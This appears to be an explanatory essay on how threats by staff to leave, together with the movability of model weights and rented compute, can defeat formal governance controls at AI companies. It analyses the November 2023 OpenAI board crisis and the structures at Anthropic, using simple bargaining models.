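# Exit threats in AI governance: how moving staff, model weights and compute can defeat formal controls

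## What AI governance tries to control, and which parts of an AI company can move

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company arrangements through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it works by giving someone the right to make a decision, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive, a trust's right to choose directors, or a regulator's right to forbid a sale. An exit threat is a threat by staff, partners or owners to take their contribution elsewhere unless the holder of such a right changes a decision. The best-known example dates from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, and he returned within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft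 (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

That episode reflects a general difficulty. Every legal control binds a particular thing, such as a company, a person, a copy of a model, a building or a market. An AI company's value lies in several things, some of which can move elsewhere, and it is unclear whom the control still binds if the valuable parts leave.

### What a frontier AI company consists of

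Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. They need people, model weights, compute, data and money, and their legal control over each is different.

An AI company has less control over its staff than over its other assets. Under an employment contract, the company pays for a person's working time and normally owns the code and inventions they produce on the job. The contract can also oblige them to keep trade secrets, which are valuable confidential information that the law protects against improper taking or use. But the person keeps their skill when they leave. An engineer who has spent three years learning why large training runs fail takes that judgement to the next job, and it is hard to distinguish from the former employer's trade secrets.

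Staff usually hold shares as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that startups have little cash, so they pay scarce people with a share of future profits. It uses the term "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who is both essential to a company and holds a large stake in its future profits. An unhappy superstakeholder can stop the company's work, which gives them more leverage than a shareholder who can only sell.

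AI models have begun to hold some of the know-how that only staff used to have. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that its own models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). When an engineer resigns, the company keeps the models that did much of the work. This weakens a threat to resign, but it is hard to judge by how much, since the engineer may be able to use a model that is nearly as good at a rival.

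Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a company stores them as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Companies protect weights mainly through secrecy, access controls and contracts with anyone who gets to use them. If a thief or a careless partner copies the file, the developer still has the original but loses the power to decide who runs the model. Once many people have copies, no court order can reliably restore that power.

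Compute means the chips, data centres and power a company uses to train and run models. AI companies rent much of it. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its deals with SpaceX add up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some contracts last a year and others twenty. The total keeps growing. An amended filing of 10 November 2026 put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

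The three cloud suppliers are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and the company warned in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic can use its software to shift work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it has begun to set up its own data centres with outside partners, at a rent that Forlini puts at $125.2 billion over five years. A data centre stays where it is, but when one developer's contract ends, the owner can rent the same chips to another.

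Training data comes from the public web, publishers and other owners who license it, and customers' use of the product where the terms allow that. Data can be copied as easily as weights. But a licence normally covers only the company that signed it, so a departing team might be able to take the files without having the right to train on them.

Investors who have paid a company for new shares cannot ask for their money back, but they can sell the shares or refuse to put in more. Refusal matters most to a company with large bills ahead. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts the money it had on hand before the listing at about $131 billion. Together these sums cover less than a quarter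 of the $900.9 billion, and the rest has to come from revenue or from people who have not yet promised anything.

Each of these parts is worth much less on its own. Weights need compute to run, and researchers need it to carry out the experiments they plan. A threat to leave is therefore far stronger if the destination already has the other parts, as Microsoft did in 2023.

### The main kinds of formal control

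In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires senior managers, approves the budget and decides whether to sell the business. In a startup, the most influential shareholders are often venture capital funds. They buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights such as earlier repayment, and insist on board seats. Fan and Nguyen mention NetScaler, a startup where one fund, Sequoia, ended up with 60% of the ownership and the founder with 3%. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional company in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially.

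A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. The Delaware Code, in *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), describes it as a company that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A companion section, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

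This form gives directors more freedom than it takes away. On 29 July 2026 a Delaware judge ruled for the first time on the duties of such directors, including in a sale of control, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. An ordinary board that sells control of its company must normally seek the best price it can reasonably get, which lawyers call the Revlon duty. The judge held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, so its board may turn down a higher bid for the sake of the mission. A board that instead sacrifices the mission for a higher bid faces few consequences. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the people who are supposed to benefit have no right to sue, and that courts defer heavily to directors when shareholders do. The status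 has also been easier to drop since 2020, when, as Cooley notes, Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of stockholders to approve converting into or out of it.

Nonprofit control places a charity above the business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only those directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce them. OpenAI is the main current example. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, which does the commercial work. OpenAI Group is itself a public benefit corporation, so one company can be subject to both kinds of control. The nonprofit can also halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from the campaigners at Not For Private Gain. This power is more specific than most boards have over a product, but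 it covers only models that OpenAI Group itself would release.

A trust can also hold the right to choose directors. The trustees own a special class of shares that lets them elect directors but gives them no claim on profits, so they gain nothing from a higher share price. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of that company's board, works this way.

A company's own safety policy is a published commitment about how it will test its models and which safeguards it will have in place before it develops or releases more dangerous ones. The company can rewrite this policy, so unless a law or contract gives it some outside force, how firm it is depends on who runs the company at the time.

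Public law can reach further, because a legislature chooses what its rules apply to. It can regulate whoever develops a model, the model itself, the data centre, the export of chips, or sales to customers in its territory. Officials also have powers that predate AI. OpenAI completed its latest restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. A government can also stop buying from a company. In February 2026, President Trump told US federal agencies to stop buying from Anthropic after it refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, a dispute that Nolan describes.

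| Control | What it legally attaches to | Can that thing move? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | One company | The company stays; its staff can resign |
| Nonprofit control | One company, through the choice of its directors | The company stays; staff and partners can leave it |
| Public benefit corporation | One company and its directors | The company stays, but stockholders can vote to give up the status |
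| Trust that elects directors | A class of shares in one company | The shares stay; a new firm that former staff set up has no such class |
| Employment contract | A person | Yes, within limits that differ from place to place |
| Safety policy | The models of one company | Yes; a copy that someone else runs is outside the policy |
| Law on developers | Whoever builds a model | Yes, to another country, if the law stops at the border |
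| Law on data centres or chips | A site or a piece of hardware | Buildings no; chips yes, with effort |
| Law on sales or use | A market | No; a seller can only give up the customers |

Nearly all the controls that AI companies have designed for themselves apply to a single company. They determine who may give orders inside it, so they don't bind a team that has left to work elsewhere. A law on sales is harder to escape by moving, since a developer that relocates its whole staff abroad still wants the same customers. A control can also fail without any part of the company moving, if the people who hold the power expect a walkout and give in.

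### Having the right to decide, and making the decision stick

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior, such as a board, can always overrule a subordinate, such as the management, but each must spend effort to learn which projects are good. The superior learns this with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite project, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. If a board can judge for itself 20% of the time and the management 90% of the time, the management's favourite goes through 72% of the time, even though the board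 keeps its formal right to refuse.

In that basic model, only ignorance weakens a superior's authority. Aghion and Tirole leave out an option to quit because they assume that no decision by the superior makes the subordinate worse off than having no project at all. They remark that quitting would be a natural addition once the superior's choice can impose a large loss on the subordinate. Staff who expect a board's decision to wipe out the value of their shares are in that position, so even a perfectly informed board could fail to enforce its decision. An older definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote from the economist Herbert Simon, fits this case better. For Simon, a boss has authority only as long as the worker permits it, and the worker stops obeying outside an "area of acceptance", even though the boss keeps the formal right to decide.

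The economist Albert Hirschman called people's options at that point exit and voice. Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means objecting from inside it. Hirschman (1994), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an excerpt from his 1970 book of that name, observed that voice becomes fatally weak when an organisation's most valuable members leave. When safety researchers resign in protest, for example, the colleagues who stay have fewer allies in the next argument. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. The magazine Policy Options applies Hirschman's point to politics, where citizens' complaints count for more because they could switch parties, stop voting or emigrate. An exit threat is voice backed by the possibility of leaving. Staff can use it to push for an earlier release of a model or to oppose a release they think reckless. It succeeds most completely when the people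 it is aimed at believe the staff would leave, and nobody has to go.

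## What makes a threat to leave credible

A board has good reason to believe a threat to resign only if the staff would be better off leaving than living with its decision. Even then, it has good reason to give way only if losing the staff would be worse for the board than changing the decision. Either of these conditions can hold without the other, so it helps to write them separately.

### Two inequalities

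Let A be the value to the staff of accepting the decision and staying, and L the value to them of leaving. L is their outside option, meaning what they would get elsewhere. Both cover everything the staff care about, including shares, colleagues and whether they approve of what the company is doing. Their threat is credible if

L > A

Now take the decision-maker, here a board. Let X be the board's loss if the staff leave, and Y its loss if it gives way, which includes some of its authority in the next dispute. The threat is effective if

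X > Y

A board can seldom be sure that the staff will leave, so it weighs the harm an exit would do, multiplied by the probability of an exit, against the harm of giving way. If an exit would be twice as bad for the board as giving way, it gives way only if it thinks the staff are more likely than not to leave.

In this invented example, a company is worth 100 to its staff until a board decision cuts that to 70, so A = 70. The value of leaving depends on what the staff would find where they go.

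| What the leavers would have | L | Credible when A = 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Only each other | 40 | No |
| Compute | 50 | No |
| A licence to the company's weights | 65 | No |
| A licence to the weights and compute | 85 | Yes |

The staff can credibly threaten to go only if they have both. Leaving would then be worth 85 to them, less than the original 100, so they would rather stay if the board reverses its decision. If leaving were worth 110, they would go whatever the board did, and the board would gain nothing by giving way.

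Changing one contract term reverses the result. Suppose the destination is the company's own cloud supplier, and the supply contract bars it from providing compute for a year to any team it hires from the company. The leavers would have the weights but little compute to run them on. L would fall from 85 to 65, below A at 70, and a board that knew the contract could ignore the threat. A clause ending the licence as soon as the licensee hired a large part of the staff would also work, by lowering L to 50. The company could also raise A. If it had promised to buy back staff shares at their pre-decision price, and this raised A from 70 to 90, staff would do better to stay even if the best destination were available. None of these terms adds to the board's formal powers or takes away anyone's freedom to resign.

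X is harder to estimate when a company has a social mission. An ordinary board mainly fears for the company's value. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that at OpenAI in November 2023, a senior manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. For a director who thinks this way, X might be close to zero, and then no threat to leave would work. But X also depends on where the staff go. The work that worried the board may slow down if they scatter among a dozen employers, but if they regroup at one firm that has the weights and the compute, the work continues and the board loses its say over it. So a good destination raises X as well as L, at least for a board that cares more about the technology than about the company.

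### Why people, weights and compute are worth more together

In the illustration, compute alone adds 10 to the value of leaving and a licence alone adds 25, but the two together add 45. Economists call inputs complementary when each is worth more with the others than without them. A team with plenty of chips but no weights, for instance, has to train a new model from scratch.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) is a classic account of how this affects bargaining. It treats ownership of an asset as the right to exclude others from using it, and illustrates this with a luxury yacht. Learning a special cuisine would cost the yacht's chef 100 and make his meals worth 240 to a rich customer, the tycoon. Nobody can write a detailed contract in advance, so everyone bargains after the chef has learned. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of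 both the skipper and the tycoon, so he expects a third of the 240, or 80, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to share only with the tycoon, because skippers are easy to replace, so he expects 120 and learns.

Hart and Moore then divide the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, the tycoon must agree terms with both before he can gain anything from his own efforts. They conclude that one party should own both pieces, because two separate owners could each withhold a piece that everyone else needs.

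An AI company usually owns its weights and rents much of its compute, so in the yacht example it has the galley and a supplier has the hull. A supplier that also gets a licence to the weights can use the whole yacht and lacks only a crew. This gives the staff somewhere else to go. The chef cannot threaten to leave, because Hart and Moore assume that there are no other yachts nearby. An AI company can lock its staff out of its systems, but this gives it much less power over them if another firm can give them access to equivalent ones. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI company can replace one supplier's chips with another's more easily than a yacht's owner can replace the hull, and a company that can switch suppliers is harder to hold up.

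Ownership also explains little about staff, whom nobody owns. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, traces power to access to a critical resource as well as to ownership. The resource may be a machine, an idea or one person's talent. Their later paper, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Its institutional investors disliked where it was heading and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many senior executives and some important clients went with him. They had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, which gave him power over them that the agency's owners lacked.

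Rajan and Zingales argue that walkouts like this became easier as finance became easier to get, because a departing team could raise money and buy its own equipment. An advertising team needs little equipment, but a team that trains frontier models needs compute on a scale that few firms have, so its threat to leave may depend on the handful of firms that could host it.

How much departures hurt a company depends on whether it can replace the people who leave. In a presidential address to the American Finance Association, Rajan (2012) argued that outside financiers gain real control over a young firm only once its founder has made everyone in it replaceable, including herself. Until then, departures would do the firm a lot of harm, so the people in it can overrule the financiers.

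### Getting everyone to move at once

So far the example has treated the staff as one person, but each employee chooses separately, and the best choice depends on what the others do. An engineer who leaves alone gives up a team and perhaps some shares, while the company carries on much as before. But if everyone else has already left, staying means working for a company that can barely function.

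Suppose leaving is worth 40 to someone who goes alone and 85 if everyone goes, while staying is worth 70 if nobody leaves and 15 if everyone else does. If both values change linearly with s, the share of staff who leave, then leaving is worth 40 + 45s and staying is worth 70 − 55s, which are equal at s = 0.3. An employee who expects fewer than 30% of colleagues to leave will stay, and one who expects more will go. A full exodus and no exodus are both stable outcomes, and the same people with the same contracts could end up in either, depending on what they expect of each other.

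A public letter with a running count changes those expectations without requiring anyone to resign first, because the signatories threaten to leave only if the board refuses their demands. Everyone, including the board, can watch the number rise, and once it passes the threshold, waverers have their own reason to join. American labour law may also reduce the risk of signing. According to the law firm Constangy, the National Labor Relations Act generally protects non-supervisory employees who act together over their employment, and the OpenAI staff's actions could qualify.

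A host can also make the threat more credible by promising a job to anyone who wants one. Fortune (2023) credits such a promise from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with forcing the OpenAI board to act. If a promise like this raises the value of leaving without colleagues from 40 to 65, the threshold in the example drops from 30% to about 7%.

Signatures are weaker evidence than resignations, and a board has to discount them when it estimates p. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, has said there was pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, suspects that many of Aschenbrenner's colleagues signed to protect themselves. Still, a reluctant signatory might well have followed the others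 out, because in the example, once 90% of the staff have gone, staying is worth about 20 and leaving about 80.

### Amoral drift, and who causes it

Shareholders also have a coordination problem, which can push a company away from its social aims even when most shareholders share those aims. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this amoral drift. They assume that many shareholders would give up some profit to prevent harm, but only when they feel responsible for the choice. In their example, a company can make $100 and cause no pollution, or make $150 and cause $60 of damage. A shareholder who weights the damage by λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean option if 100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6.

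Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and announces that if he wins control, he will buy out the remaining shareholders at $110. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will almost certainly not decide the outcome, and so feels hardly any responsibility for it. If the bid succeeds, selling brings $120 instead of $110. If it fails, selling still brings $120, and the seller can buy the shares back for $100. Everyone therefore sells, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder turns a company that cost him $120 into a dirty one worth $150. The reverse bid would lose money, because a buyer who paid $150 for the dirty company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100. The risk of a takeover like the first pushes a board that wants to stay clean towards the dirty option.

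Hart and Zingales concede that the unrestricted takeover market in their example no longer exists in the United States. Delaware court rulings have made it very hard to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out. Many companies also use a poison pill, a defence that in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Shareholders do feel responsible when they vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift may remain because directors believe the law obliges them to maximise share value, a belief the two consider mistaken.

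*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, but traces the pressure to superstakeholders among the staff and suppliers, who wanted profit as much as any investor. When the chapter appeared in 2025, both companies were private and had limited ordinary shareholders' power over the board, so a hostile bid posed little danger. Losing a superstakeholder could ruin the company, while a sale by an ordinary shareholder would do little harm. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

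Rajan and Zingales describe delayed vesting, under which employees earn their shares by staying for a set time, as additional glue that binds an organisation. An employee who would forfeit valuable shares by leaving has a lower L. This effect lasts only while the shares are valuable, because people who expect their shares to become worthless lose nothing by forfeiting them. In the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, outside investors were backing out of purchases of staff shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Equity may therefore hold staff through ordinary disagreements but fail to hold them when a board does something drastic.

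The 2025 argument depends on the companies being private. If an AI company goes public, its new outside shareholders could bring back some of the pressure that Hart and Zingales described, on top of the pressure from staff and suppliers.

### Money, loyalty or belief

The superstakeholder argument assumes that employees with shares behave like profit-seeking investors. The OpenAI letter fits that assumption, but it fits other explanations about as well. Staff may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because they believed in the company's work and thought the board was about to wreck it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, took part in the dismissal as a director, then signed the letter and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. His actions are compatible with any of these motives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers only speculation about what happened,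 as it acknowledges, and Fried and Reiter remark that people's real motives are often hidden, sometimes even from themselves.

Later departures suggest that money is not all that matters. Several of OpenAI's safety and governance staff left in 2024, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly, as Lawfare reported. Former employees also campaigned against the company's plan to become a more conventional business, and twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on a lawsuit against it, according to Fortune. Any who still held shares were presumably arguing against their own financial interest. But the safety staff left a few at a time, and far less than 30% of the company went with them. These cases show that belief can make people leave, though they give little sign that it can make enough people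 leave together to reverse a decision.

The total of 700 signatures cannot show why employees signed the letter. Comparing individuals would give better evidence. If employees signed mainly for money, those with many unvested shares should have signed earlier than colleagues who had just joined or had little at stake. If they signed mainly out of loyalty, closeness to Altman should predict signing better than shareholdings do. A decision that raised the share price but offended the staff's principles would also help to separate money from belief, because people who cared only about money would have no reason to object.

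The motive behind a threat doesn't affect its credibility, since L and A include whatever the staff value, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. Paying staff differently could weaken a threat that rests on money but would do nothing about one that rests on loyalty or belief. Staff probably also find it easier to act together over money, because one decision can hurt every employee who holds shares, while their principles may differ.

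### Four questions to ask of any control

The two inequalities show whether a particular threat is likely to work. To judge a governance design before anyone has made a threat, it is enough to ask:

1. What does the control attach to?
2. Who can move that thing, or the parts that make it valuable?
3. Who could receive them and put them to use?
4. Does the obligation follow them to the new holder?

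Fried and Reiter's history of the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when the answers are bad. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission, and Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The board considered sales in Israel inconsistent with that mission, and in July 2021 it announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's there.

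The directors' power covered decisions made inside Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could hand over what the Israeli business needed, and the existing licensee was ready to receive it. In 2022, before the old licence had run out, Unilever gave him everything he needed to go on selling the ice cream there in perpetuity. The directors' veto did not extend to the business after the transfer, and the licensee no longer needed the company's consent for each renewal.

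## OpenAI in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, like those of Ben & Jerry's, faced a larger partner that could carry on the business without them. Much of the evidence about their defeat comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn towards profit. The case went to trial in 2026 and put private messages and sworn testimony on the public record. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims.

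### From the dismissal to the return

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. Removal became feasible only when a series of departures left the board without a majority obviously friendly to Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard about them.

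All four voted to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. On Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was to be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, California time. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned within hours. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but Murati told its chief executive, Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

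Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned that evening. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday the board rejected Altman's return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. That night Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

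The staff letter followed on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) recorded about 650 signatures and then 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati and Sutskever were among them. The signatories threatened to leave "imminently" for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

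The letter did not work at once. The Irish Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the talks, reported that on Monday the directors were still prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit. Investors were looking for grounds to sue but had no votes to replace a director, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

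By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for their views on possible directors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its executives discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, though Nadella described their input as suggestions. GeekWire learned from a less redacted version of the messages that Scott's "strong, strong no" referred to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business.

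Altman returned as chief executive that night. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced them, and both had a more investor-friendly reputation (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Taylor later testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, so the departing directors used their formal power to transfer control.

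In return, D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal, terms which suggest that the board still had some bargaining power. Smith warned Altman that this would leave his future in the hands of Summers, whom Smith called "mercurial", but Altman said he could live with it.

### What Microsoft already had

On the Monday of the staff letter, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's customers need not worry even if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said on her podcast, On With Kara Swisher (2023), adding that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work by itself. He was reassuring customers, and he also said he wanted to keep working with OpenAI whatever its board decided. But a director who heard the interview could reasonably conclude that the work would continue even if OpenAI collapsed.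 Nadella had a commercial reason to make Microsoft sound self-sufficient, and his claim to have the people, compute and data is better supported for some of these than for others.

He was right about compute. Microsoft's 2019 investment had made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, so the models already ran in its data centres and no chips would have had to move. Confino called Microsoft's power to withhold compute its "trump card" over a board it could not outvote. Supplying a new team would have been more difficult, because ChatGPT's customers depended on the same data centres and Nadella had promised to support whoever stayed at OpenAI. The new team might have had to wait for capacity.

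Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology. In 2022 Nadella had pushed for the startup's know-how as well, complaining in an email to his lieutenants that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". Microsoft's deals came to include that know-how, a licence to build commercial products from the technology, and a right to place 20 Microsoft employees at OpenAI.

Under the early agreements, Microsoft's licence excluded anything OpenAI developed once it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The exclusion was supposed to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control. But it covered only what OpenAI built, so if the same researchers had reached AGI as Microsoft employees, their work would presumably have belonged to Microsoft from the start.

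Nadella's claim that Microsoft had the people is the least convincing. Microsoft had engineers who worked on OpenAI's infrastructure, but it had invested in OpenAI in 2019 partly because Scott was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella told Swisher that any organisation ultimately comes down to its human capital. In his deposition he said that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to leave and join competitors, which suggests that Microsoft did not already have all the people it needed. Microsoft estimated that absorbing them would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI.

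It is unclear what he meant by "the data". A licence to a model may not include ChatGPT users' conversations or the permissions that publishers had given only to OpenAI.

The staff were the main thing that still had to move, and that would have taken time. The subsidiary existed only on paper, and The Decoder noted a report that even Altman's move to Microsoft was not final. More than 100 OpenAI customers had meanwhile approached Anthropic. Competition authorities might also have taken an interest. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft's minority stake gave them little to examine, but that hiring the whole workforce could have changed this.

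### Whether the staff would have gone

The staff had money at stake that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, but no money had changed hands, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman returned to OpenAI. The staff would therefore have lost the sale whether they stayed under Shear or followed Altman to Microsoft, so the offer gave them a strong reason to demand his reinstatement but no reason to prefer Microsoft.

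To make up for what OpenAI's staff would lose by leaving, Microsoft would have had to match their pay and unvested shares, which it included in its $25 billion estimate. That estimate comes to about $32 million for each of 770 people, though early employees would have had far more than recent ones. Microsoft gave its assurance only verbally, and some employees doubted it, according to Best of AI's summary of later reporting by Business Insider.

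Immigration rules complicated leaving for some employees. A worker on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled staff, can generally start a new job once the new employer has filed a petition. Someone who resigns before then has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or another legal basis for staying. Microsoft was large enough to file hundreds of petitions, but doing so would have taken time. Salesforce, a software company that was also courting OpenAI's researchers, extended its offer to people on US visas, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

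Some staff later described the threat as a bluff. According to Wccftech, current and former employees told Business Insider in December 2023 that most of their colleagues did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. They considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), and expected to lose money by moving.

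These accounts show that the staff preferred the old OpenAI to Microsoft, but not that they would still have preferred OpenAI without Altman and most of their colleagues, and with shares that might be worthless. It was also easier to call the letter a bluff after it had succeeded.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, gave the 2026 jury a different reason for signing. She feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She signed to prevent an exodus, but her signature counted as one of the 747 threats to leave. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, according to a separate trial report in Piedmont Exedra.

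If the board had held firm, probably a large part of the company would have left, but far fewer than 747 people would have joined Microsoft. Others would have gone to Google, Anthropic or a startup of their own. Nadella testified that he did not want the staff to form a separate company or be recruited elsewhere (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

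### What the directors have said since

Toner's testimony is the most direct evidence that Microsoft's offer affected the outcome. She told the court that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She said it also "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

In his deposition, Sutskever identified Toner as the director who had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft's offer gave even her a reason to reconsider, because the work would have continued at Microsoft, which had no duty to that mission.

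Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He denied worrying that weekend about losing his shares. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but that later value is weak evidence of his motives in 2023.

Sutskever recalled that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed another option, a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever could not say what they were.

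A merger was the board's most promising way to replace its chief executive and his staff, because it would have brought in a new management team and perhaps enough researchers to survive a walkout. The board could dismiss him without asking Microsoft, but it may have needed Microsoft's consent to merge. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over several major decisions, including any merger, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the exhibits.

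Sutskever also called the board's dismissal process rushed and his fellow directors inexperienced, and he told the trial court that their legal advice "wasn't very good". He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

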